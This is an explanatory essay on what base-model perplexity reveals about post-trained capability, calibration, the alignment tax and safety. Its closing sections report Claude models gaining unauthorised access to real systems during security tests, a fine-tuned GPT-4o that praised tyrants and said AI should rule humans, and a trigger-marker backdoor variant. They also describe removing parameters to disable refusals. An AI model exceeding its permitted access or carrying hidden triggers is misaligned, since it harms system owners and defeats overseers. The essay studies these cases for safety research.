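| Plain statement | 4.03 | 86% |
| With words of certainty | 0.82 | 89% |
| With a hedge | −1.86 | 10% |

This reward model scored emphatic answers well below plain ones, so it doesn't simply favour confident language. But training with it would discourage hedges, and people relied on plain statements almost as often as on emphatic ones. *Relying on the Unreliable* also found that sampling at the highest temperature, which flattens the token probabilities, didn't make models prefer hedges. So a method that corrects a model's probabilities may leave its wording just as confident.

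### Early evidence

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) was mostly about base models, but it included a quick test of a model tuned with RLHF. The tuned model looked very badly calibrated, but using a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on several tasks.

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that the base model was well calibrated and that its calibration got worse after post-training. The base model and the RLHF model were about equally accurate on average on multiple-choice exams, so comparing only their exam results would not have revealed the change.

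Tian and colleagues tested whether tuned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers. Many commercial services hide token probabilities, so the researchers estimated the answer probabilities by sampling ten responses to each question. They also asked the same models to give either one answer with a numerical confidence or several answers with a confidence for each. The table gives the ECE on trivia questions (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

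| Model and source of confidence | Trivia | Science | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| ChatGPT, stated with one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| ChatGPT, stated with four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4, stated with one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| GPT-4, stated with four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

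Stated confidence was better in every case here, especially when the model had to consider several answers. The advantage was less consistent for Llama 2 70B Chat. Both measures of confidence come from the same tuned model, so comparing them doesn't show whether tuning made stated confidence better or worse.

### Base and tuned models side by side

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models with their base versions on MMLU. They scored the probabilities of all four options and ran each tuned model with and without its chat template.

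| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned without template | ECE, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
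| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Every model became more accurate and worse calibrated. (The tuned accuracies were measured with the template.) Average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.06 to 0.19 without the template and to 0.22 with it, so most of the increase comes from post-training itself.

Stated confidence also became less calibrated. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a percentage, the average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the tuned models with the template. These errors are much larger than Tian and colleagues found, partly because the test was harder. It asked for a confidence in each of four options, including the three wrong ones, and the four percentages often added up to far more than 100%.

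Part of the overconfidence depends on whether the chat format presents an answer as the model's own or as the user's. The model's confidence in the same answer was 16 to 27 percentage points higher on average when the answer was presented as its own, depending on how the researchers asked for the confidence. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with a difference of 8 to 22 points.

These comparisons cover post-training as a whole. Nakkiran and colleagues separated its stages by comparing three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with DPO on top of that. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning uses log loss and DPO doesn't. Slocum and colleagues also found that DPO worsened the ECE and Brier score of a fine-tuned Mistral model.

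van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, started with two models that had already been through post-training and gave them more RLHF. ECE rose on both sets of mathematics problems they tried, by 2.5 and 8.4 percentage points for a Qwen model and by 5.3 and 5.6 points for a Gemma model.

Tuning may also make it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured a model's uncertainty by how much 12 responses to a question varied in meaning. On trivia questions, this measure separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.875 for the base version of Llama 2 7B and 0.792 for the Chat version. On a second set of questions, the AUC was 0.778 for the base version and 0.681 for the Chat version. Spreading the 12 responses over six wordings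 of each question raised the Chat version's AUC on trivia to 0.836 but barely changed the base version's. The tuned model's answers seem to depend more on the exact wording.

### Results that don't fit

Not every experiment finds a clear rise in calibration error. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to agree with wrong answers planted in the prompt, with an extra reward for confident language. Although this training seems likely to harm calibration, ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.38).

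Training was short, at 750 steps, and Sahoo reports that the model often corrected the planted errors even before training began. He describes the starting model as pretrained only, but he also credits instruction tuning for its resistance to the errors. If the model had already been post-trained, the experiment measures the effect of a little more training on a tuned model, not the difference between a base model and a chatbot.

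*Resisting Correction* (Cataneo, 2026) found a change in the opposite direction. On 500 school mathematics problems, the ECE of Llama-3.2-3B fell from 0.65 in the base model to 0.28 in the tuned version. An ECE of 0.65 means that the base model's confidence differed from its accuracy by 65 percentage points, on average across the groups. The improvement could come entirely from the tuned model solving more problems correctly. A model that is always 90% confident has an ECE of 0.65 if it is right 25% of the time and 0.28 if it is right 62% of the time. The tuned model is still badly calibrated, since its ECE is higher than any in the MMLU table except those for the tuned Gemma 3 4B.

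Whether preference tuning raises ECE depends on the starting model, the task, the amount of training, and how much accuracy changes at the same time. The clearest evidence of harm comes from base models that were already well calibrated and answered directly.

### Repairs after training

Temperature scaling divides a model's log-probabilities by a constant $T$, then rescales the resulting probabilities so that they add up to one. Testers choose $T$ using questions with known answers. In the 70/30 example, $T=10$ would lower the probability of A from 99.98% to exactly 70%.

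A single temperature can't repair every distortion. Suppose a base model gives the right probabilities for the preferred answers to two questions, 90% and 60%. The reward gap is 0.2 on the first question and 0.4 on the second. Tuning with $\beta=0.1$ raises the probabilities to 98.5% and 98.8%, so the model is now more confident about the answer that is less likely to be right. Temperature scaling preserves the order of these two confidences, so no value of $T$ can restore both 90% and 60%. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways a temperature couldn't fix.

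Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, therefore trained a small addition to the model that predicts a separate temperature for each token. They report that this improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. Sahoo used matrix scaling, which can correct each answer option differently. After he fitted it to 200 questions, the sycophantic model's ECE on the other 800 was 0.042, down from 0.107.

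Corrected confidences can still be uninformative. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tried several corrections on the confidence that GPT-5-nano stated when judging humour. Temperature scaling reduced ECE from 0.270 to 0.130, and three methods that learn a more flexible curve from stated confidence to accuracy reduced it to 0.008. But the Brier score after these corrections was still 0.233, hardly better than the 0.25 for stating 50% every time.

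All these methods need questions with known answers, preferably similar to the ones people will ask. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) calls a match between the two sets of questions the best case, but this is hard to achieve for a general chatbot because its users ask about almost anything. Changing the temperature can also change the answers. Applying it to probabilities already recorded leaves the top answer unchanged, but Cox and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 became less accurate when they sampled its responses at temperatures that improved its measured calibration.

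Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest improving calibration without more training by showing the model its own answer as if the user had written it, then asking how likely the answer is to be right. This reduced the average ECE on MMLU by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on how they asked.

### Rewards that favour honest confidence

Developers could also change the training objective. Suppose a model gives an answer along with a confidence $q$, and the reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the confidence. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

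$$p-\big[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\big]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The expected squared-error reward is highest when the model's stated confidence $q$ equals the probability $p$ that its answer is right. That maximum is $p^2$, so the model also gets a higher reward by giving answers that are more likely to be right. An ordinary reward of 1 or 0 has no term for confidence. The squared-error reward works only if someone can check the answers, which is difficult for essays or advice.

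The split KL penalty that Slocum and colleagues proposed can also improve calibration. When $\alpha$, the weight on variety, is 1, the objective becomes a proper score for raters' preferences, apart from the influence of the starting model. In the 70/30 example, the optimal model would choose A 70% of the time. In their experiments, setting $\alpha$ moderately higher than DPO does made the model better calibrated than it was before preference tuning, with similar accuracy. Quality fell when $\alpha$ was too large, possibly because some disagreement between raters is noise. The method calibrates a model to raters' preferences, so it helps with facts only if raters can recognise them.

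*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) restored much of a Llama model's calibration by fine-tuning it again after DPO. More fine-tuning for performance moved models into what the paper calls a "non-calibratable regime", where a penalty on ECE had to be added to the training loss. Van Niekerk and colleagues rewarded answers in which a model was already confident. This slightly lowered ECE for the poorly calibrated Qwen model on mathematics and slightly raised it for the better-calibrated Gemma model. The approach is risky because confidently wrong answers also get a high reward.

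Benchmarks matter too, because developers train models to do well on them. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues pointed out that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore one that answers "I don't know" when its confidence is low. They proposed scoring a confident error below "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses 3 points, for example, a guess is worth $p-3(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only when the chance $p$ of being right is above 75%. This rewards a model for answering only when $p$ is above that threshold. It doesn't test whether the model's confidence separates an 80% chance from a 99% chance, so it can't replace a measurement of calibration.

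### Missing results and what users need

Few developers publish such measurements. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports for nine recent models and model families: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, gpt-oss and Olmo 3. Each report includes dozens of benchmark results, but none includes calibration. The review is an illustration and may have missed isolated cases, but it covers most of the best-known developers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense blame habit, because most of these benchmarks already judge answers right or wrong, and testers would only need to add a confidence for each answer to measure calibration.

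Good calibration helps users decide which answers to check. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If one expresses doubt mainly about the answers it gets wrong, a doctor can check those and rely more on the rest. If the other sounds equally certain about everything, the doctor has to check every answer or accept that one in ten is wrong. Software that acts on a model's answers and asks a person for help only when confidence is low also depends on calibration. But *DiCal* (2026) warns that even good calibration may lead people to trust answers that are wrong. When a well-calibrated model is 95% confident, about one in twenty of its answers will still be wrong.

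Perplexity can't replace the missing calibration results. Two models can have the same perplexity on a set of yes-or-no questions and very different calibration. A model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time has a loss of 0.611 nats and an ECE of zero. One that is always 95% confident and right 81% of the time has the same loss but an ECE of 0.14, so its confidence is much less reliable even though it gives more right answers.

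The calibration of a model's answers has almost no effect on its perplexity on ordinary text. Correcting the base model that was 70% confident and right 60% of the time would lower its loss by 0.023 nats per question, or about 0.0002 nats per token over a 100-token passage. Perplexity is an even weaker measure of stated confidence. A model can predict very well where people write "I'm 80% sure" without being right 80% of the time when it writes that itself.

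A stronger base model isn't necessarily better calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error among base models that answered directly. Most published perplexities describe models before preference tuning, which can change calibration a great deal. A hospital choosing a chatbot would learn more by asking the finished product a few hundred medical questions with known answers, recording its stated confidence each time, and checking how often it was right at each confidence level.

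## The alignment tax and the abilities gained after pretraining

Preference tuning usually raises a model's loss on ordinary text and often makes it overconfident, but it may not make the model less able. Researchers call any ability that a model loses through this tuning an alignment tax, where alignment means getting a model to behave as people intend. If post-training raised or lowered every model's ability by the same amount, a ranking of base models would still hold afterwards. Premise 5 is doubtful when post-training changes some models much more than others.

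### Three costs with one name

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, describe the alignment tax as a concern that aligned models may be weaker than raw ones. A tester can look for it by comparing benchmark scores before and after tuning. The term can also mean a rise in loss on ordinary text, or the extra labour, money and time that alignment takes. For example, Faisal reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) that in late November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks over concerns about AI that improves itself. The delay slows Anthropic down, but it doesn't lower any existing model's score or raise its loss.

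Loss can rise without lowering a benchmark score. Suppose tuning squares all of a base model's probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. Three options with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 then get 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. If real text follows the original probabilities, the loss rises from 0.90 to 1.02 nats and the perplexity from 2.45 to 2.77. But the order of the options stays the same, so a model that picks the most probable one will answer every multiple-choice question as before. In a more extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, but it could be arbitrarily capable.

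Tuning generally makes language models worse at predicting ordinary text, but it can improve their exam scores. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense compared six open models with their base versions, and all six scored higher on MMLU after tuning.

### What early tuning cost

Askell and colleagues tested a very mild form of alignment that leaves the network unchanged. Before each request, they inserted 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. They compared models' scores on two sets of Python exercises with and without this prompt. Smaller models did significantly worse with it, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, which would also have had lower perplexities, did noticeably better.

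On Lambada, a test of predicting a missing word, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every model size. Changing the layout of the test text affected those scores much more than the prompt did. Askell and colleagues caution that stronger forms of alignment might reduce performance more than a prompt does.

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar pattern with RLHF, a stronger form of alignment training. Their small models did worse on many tests after the training, while their large ones did as well as before or better.

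*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI tuned GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT, using demonstrations and comparisons from about 40 contractors. Contractors preferred the responses of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. They even preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the untuned model with 175 billion. Loss falls with size within a family like GPT-3, so the larger untuned model was almost certainly better at predicting ordinary text, and anyone choosing by perplexity would have picked it over the smaller model that contractors preferred.

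Tuning did lower some benchmark scores. Without a correction, the tuned models did worse than GPT-3 on two reading tests (SQuAD and DROP), a test of choosing sensible endings (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these losses by adding a term to the RLHF objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\ln\pi(z)\big]$$

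The first two terms are the reward and the KL penalty from ordinary RLHF. In the third, $z$ is a passage from the pretraining data $D$, and $\gamma$ sets the term's weight. Raising $\ln\pi(z)$ lowers the loss on that passage, so the model continues some of its pretraining while it learns from rewards. The KL penalty can't replace this term, because it compares the tuned model with its starting version only on responses to prompts.

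The pretraining mix greatly reduced the drops in benchmark scores, and contractors liked the responses about as much as before. This is some evidence that the lost ability is connected to higher loss on ordinary text. But the mix also gave the model more practice with the knowledge and skills in the pretraining text, so we can't conclude that the higher loss caused the lower scores.

In the same study, Ouyang and colleagues also report a contrasting result from the stage before reinforcement learning, when they trained GPT-3 for 16 passes over the contractors' demonstrations. The loss on held-out demonstrations started to get worse after the first pass, but further passes improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings, so stopping at the lowest loss would have produced a model that people rated lower.

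The benchmarks also differed from how customers used the models. Only about 18% of customers' use was classification and question answering, while about 57% was open-ended writing and brainstorming. Most customers might therefore never have noticed the tax, though those translating from French could have.

Developers can also reduce the tax after training. In 2024 Lin and colleagues studied losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering after RLHF. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that model merging worked best among the remedies they compared. In its simplest form, merging averages each parameter's values before and after tuning:

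$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=(1-a)\,\theta_{\text{before}}+a\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

Setting $a$ to 0 gives the starting model, and 1 gives the tuned one. Values in between can keep much of the new behaviour while recovering some of the lost ability. According to the survey, such methods reduce the tax but don't eliminate it.

### The tax on reasoning models

Recent work mostly concerns reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering. *Safety Tax* (2025) examines safety training that comes after reasoning training. The reasoning training had made the models less safe, and training them on safety data restored their safety but lowered their accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. The size of this tax depended on the data. Training on DirectRefusal, a dataset of direct refusals, restored more safety than training on the SafeChain dataset but lowered accuracy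 more.

*Safety Tax* concludes that the trade-off seems unavoidable, but it tested only models trained on reasoning first and safety second. The 2025 survey goes further and defines the tax as a loss that safety tuning "will inevitably" cause. Whether the loss is inevitable should be settled by experiment, not by definition. The large models that Askell and colleagues tested with their prompt are a counterexample for at least one kind of alignment.

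*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) has a more useful definition. Let $J_r$ be a model's reasoning performance, $\theta_0$ its parameters before safety training and $\theta$ its parameters afterwards. The change is

$$\Delta_r = J_r(\theta)-J_r(\theta_0)$$

If $\Delta_r$ is negative, its size is the tax. If it is zero or positive, there is no tax.

The alignment tax is measured here from $\theta_0$, which is a finished reasoning model, not a base model. Suppose a base model solves 20% of a set of problems, reasoning training raises this to 60%, and safety training then lowers it to 56%. The alignment tax is 4 percentage points, but the final model still scores 36 points higher than the base model. All three versions have the same base-model perplexity, so it can't be used to detect either change.

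Researchers have proposed many ways to lower the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that safety examples with shorter reasoning give a better trade-off. It also describes methods that filter safety examples written by an existing reasoning model, or that freeze the parameters most important for reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* first teaches a model to reason about safety, then selects training examples of moderate difficulty, and finally uses reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

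The alignment tax was therefore still an active research problem in November 2026, at least for reasoning models that get separate safety training. The tax on the leading commercial models is harder to estimate, because a developer that trains for safety and ability together may have no version without the safety training to compare against.

### Why reinforcement learning can add ability without lowering loss

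The gains from post-training can be much larger than the tax. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem with a checkable answer, such as a calculation or a program, several times. A checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more probable. Srivastava and Aggarwal explain that this method trains a model on complete solutions, while pretraining rewards it for imitating the next token.

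A base model's loss can't reflect the effects of later training, because it is measured before that training begins. Measuring loss again afterwards wouldn't fix the problem. A perplexity test supplies the real text up to each position, whereas a model solving a problem has to continue from what it has already written, including any errors.

Suppose a solution has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 98% of the time. If one uncorrected error ruins the solution, the model will succeed 36% of the time. If it learns to notice and repair half its errors, it will succeed about 61% of the time. A test that scores only the next step of a correct solution doesn't measure this skill, so the loss can stay the same.

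### How the capability index works

Kaplan compared base-model losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the index's method. The index links many benchmarks of different difficulty, so it can still measure progress after any one of them saturates.

Each model $m$ gets a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ gets a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $a_b$. Using the S-shaped function $\sigma$ from the reward model, and ignoring points that a model could get by guessing, a basic version predicts

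$$\text{score}_{m,b}=\sigma\big(a_b(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 130 and 150, and both have a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 should score 73% on the first and 27% on the second. A model with a capability of 150 should score 88% and 50%. In practice, the scores are known, and software finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit them. Two models can therefore get comparable index scores even if they took different tests, as long as other results link those tests.

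Ho and colleagues used about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. They acknowledge that one number oversimplifies a model's abilities, that developers can train for particular benchmarks, and that scores depend on how testers run the models. According to the web notes *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's public ones.

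### Similar losses, different abilities

*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese news article, has the fullest account of Kaplan's figures. The losses below are for base models, and the index scores are for the models after post-training.

| Model | Developer's own loss measure | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
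| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Anthropic internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
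| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1, a reasoning model, scores 15.5 points higher. The three Sonnets also have nearly the same loss, but their scores rise by 10.5 points from the first model to the last. A ranking by loss would treat the models in each group as roughly equal.

Ranking by loss puts GPT-4.5 clearly ahead of o3, but GPT-4.5 scores 12 points less. Only o3 is a reasoning model, so this isn't a fair test of which base model was better. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o are more comparable because neither is a reasoning model. Of those two, the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher, as premise 5 would predict. These few results suggest that better pretraining helped, but that OpenAI's move to reasoning models helped more.

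Faisal reports that Kaplan thinks loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. Even the lower bound depends on competent post-training, because a developer can tune a good base model badly.

Loss predicts the index score much better among the recent Claude models. For the seven from 2026 in the table, the correlation between the two is −0.95. Loss still doesn't rank them perfectly, since the August internal model has both a lower loss and a lower score than Opus 5.5. Both measures also improved over the year, so part of the correlation could come from post-training advances that coincided with pretraining advances.

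### Why the two companies' losses aren't comparable

Faisal explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. Every Claude model in the table has a much lower loss than any OpenAI model, but this doesn't show that Claude models predict text better. GPT-4o's loss is more than three times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, yet the two models are only 3 points apart on the index.

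Anthropic's loss fell by 24% from Claude 1 (0.313) to Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's fell by 23% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Despite these similar falls, the companies may not have made equal progress in pretraining, because the two test texts probably have different entropies.

The index puts both companies' models on one scale, but the test conditions differed. According to 机器之心, Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's models in their public one. The 3-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore come partly from the difference in testing. This is less of a concern for the gaps among GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, because all four are OpenAI models.

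Loss and ability can also diverge widely over time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's public index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and developers put more effort into reinforcement learning. This speedup began during the long period when, as Mowshowitz pointed out, OpenAI's loss stayed flat.

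### How much progress happens at the same perplexity

Ivanov tried to measure the size of the gains that perplexity misses. For his 19 open-weight reasoning models, he fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch's public index from the normalized loss $L$ of its base model and its release date:

$$\text{index}=k+bL+ct$$

Here $t$ is the date in years, and $k$, $b$ and $c$ are constants, where $c$ is the yearly gain among models with the same base-model loss. Ivanov estimates $c$ at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0.

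He estimated that the best open-weight score rose by 13.3 points a year in the era of reasoning models, so 6.9 points is 52% of a year's gain, with an interval of 35% to 75%. A new open model should therefore score about 7 points more than a year-old one with the same base-model perplexity, equal to about six months of progress for the best open models.

In the formula, loss and date together account for 90% of the variation in scores ($R^2 = 0.90$), so loss alone may account for less. The date term adds only about 10 points over the 18 months of the study. The models vary widely in size, which tends to strengthen the link between loss and ability.

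We also can't attribute all 6.9 points to post-training. The date term includes the effect of anything that improved over time without lowering the loss on Ivanov's test text, such as longer reasoning, training aimed at the benchmarks in the index, and pretraining data that improved task scores more than prediction. Errors in the measured losses could also inflate the date term, because newer models tend to have lower losses and the formula would attribute some of the effect of those lower losses to the date. The 52% figure is also weak because it divides an average trend across all 19 models by the trend of the best ones.

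Still, these problems would have to be very large to overturn either half of the result. Perplexity is a good guide to the differences among these models, but on its own it misses roughly half the pace of progress. That share may differ elsewhere, and at OpenAI it seems to have been much larger from 2023 to late 2025.

Premise 5 is therefore most reliable for base models that are far apart in loss and go through similar post-training. A buyer comparing two companies' products usually can't check either condition. The older product's post-training may also be a year behind, so its base model would need a lower loss to compensate.

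Ivanov concludes that the proposed limits on base-model perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress, if his result holds for the leading closed models, which he considers far from certain. His estimate comes from a period when developers were free to improve both stages of training. Under a limit, companies might speed up post-training by moving researchers and computing power into it. But post-training might also slow down without better base models to start from, and the limit would then have a larger effect than he estimates.

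## What perplexity can and cannot show about safety

Pachocki wants shared limits on perplexity because he thinks models are becoming harder to supervise. His proposal therefore depends on premise 6, that perplexity is relevant to safety. Safety covers several properties of a model, and perplexity is a much better guide to some than to others.

### Capability, disposition and reliability

A dangerous capability is a model's ability to do something harmful, such as finding an unknown flaw in a bank's software and writing a program that exploits it. A harmful disposition is a tendency to do such things unprompted, or to help anyone who asks to do them. Reliability under pressure is whether a model keeps behaving well when a task is long, every permitted approach has failed, or someone is trying to trick it.

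Loss on ordinary text can roughly indicate a model's capabilities. A model that predicts code well has usually learned a lot about how programs work, which also helps it find their flaws. But a specific danger may barely affect the average loss. Suppose one in 10,000 tokens of a test comes from papers on dangerous viruses. If a developer removes such papers from the training data and the model's loss on those tokens rises by one nat, the average rises by only 0.0001 nats. O'Brien and colleagues tried this kind of filtering in 2025. Their models resisted extensive later training on biological threats, and the researchers saw no damage to unrelated abilities.

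Disposition is much harder to infer from the loss. A base model learns to predict every kind of writer. To get a low loss on a thriller, it has to predict the poisoner as well as the detective, but this doesn't mean it shares the poisoner's disposition. An assistant's character comes mostly from post-training, so a developer could make a careful assistant and a reckless one from the same base model, and the base-model perplexity would be the same for both.

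Perplexity also cannot show how reliably a model behaves under pressure, because it is measured on existing text, without the model having to make decisions such as what to do after a tenth failed attempt at a task.

### Rare acts and averages

Suppose a chatbot does something harmful in one of every 100,000 responses, and each response is 500 tokens long. Its developer makes a repaired version that never does it and is otherwise the same. On text without the harmful behaviour, the original gives each response 99.999% of the probability that the repaired version gives it. If $\epsilon$ is the share of harmful responses and $n$ is the length of a response, the repair lowers the average loss by

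$$\frac{-\ln(1-\epsilon)}{n}\approx\frac{\epsilon}{n}=\frac{0.00001}{500}=0.00000002 \text{ nats per token}$$

This difference in loss is 0.00000002, which is too small to see in OpenAI's published losses because they have at most three decimal places. Yet a service that writes 100 million responses a day would produce the harmful behaviour 1,000 times a day, or once in every 100,000 responses.

Much more common behaviour is also nearly invisible:

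| Share of responses with the behaviour | Fall in loss when it disappears (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000002 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00000002 |

Perplexity can even get worse when a model becomes safer. If the harmful behaviour appears in one of every 100,000 responses in the test text, and the original model matches that rate exactly, a repaired version that cuts the rate to one in 100 million has a loss about 0.0000001 nats per token higher.

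These figures hold only if the test includes situations in which the model might misbehave. If a model misbehaves only after a certain phrase that never occurs in the test, the behaviour does not affect the score.

Standard calibration measures have a similar limitation. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that these measures won't detect when a model in an automated system takes an action to which it assigned very low probability.

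Developers find rare acts by searching for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases and missed a batch that contained the fourth. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. This review found the same four cases and no others of similar or greater severity.

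Four incidents in 481 million transcripts are so few that an average over all the transcripts would have hidden them. The figure isn't the rate at which Claude breaks into systems when it has the chance, because most of those transcripts gave it no chance.

### Compressed models

Compressing a model is a practical way to test premise 6. Moderate compression usually raises perplexity only slightly. In published tests of the AWQ method, storing Llama 2 7B's parameters in 4 bits each raised its WikiText perplexity from 5.47 to 5.60, and storing them in 3 bits raised it to 6.24.

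*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) tested three models and five compression methods on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy and fairness. Models stored in 4 bits were about as trustworthy as the originals, and some did better on ethics and fairness. Storing models in 3 bits significantly reduced trustworthiness, and pruning half of a model's parameters also reduced it. Scores on ordinary tasks didn't reveal the added risk.

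*Beyond Perplexity* (2024), by Xu and colleagues, found that compression sometimes made models write less toxic text but increased their bias in tasks that involved judging people. Toxicity may have fallen only because the models wrote worse text. The effects also differed between social groups. Quantization mostly preserved a model's existing level of bias, whereas pruning quickly increased it.

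A nearly unchanged perplexity is mildly reassuring about 4-bit quantization, and a 14% rise at 3 bits is a reason to investigate further. But an engineer couldn't have learned from perplexity which aspects of safety had changed, or in which direction.

A deliberate change can make a model much less safe while leaving it almost as useful. In 2024 Wei and colleagues looked for the parameters in Llama 2 chat models that mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for ordinary tasks. Removing these parameters, about 3% of the total, badly weakened the models' safeguards but had little effect on their general usefulness.

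### Narrow fine-tuning and broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not mentioning them. The examples were all about code. The resulting model sometimes praised tyrants, gave dangerous advice or said AI should rule over humans. On eight open-ended questions chosen to bring this out, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

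A model fine-tuned on secure code didn't become broadly harmful. Neither did one trained on the same insecure code with requests that gave a legitimate reason for it, such as a class on computer security. The two models trained on insecure code learned to predict the same programs, but only the one trained without that context became broadly harmful. A tester who measured their loss on that code would have had little reason to worry about one more than the other.

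Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the request contained a certain marker. It gave harmful answers to the open-ended questions less than 0.1% of the time without the marker and about half the time with it. Ordinary text would almost never contain the marker.

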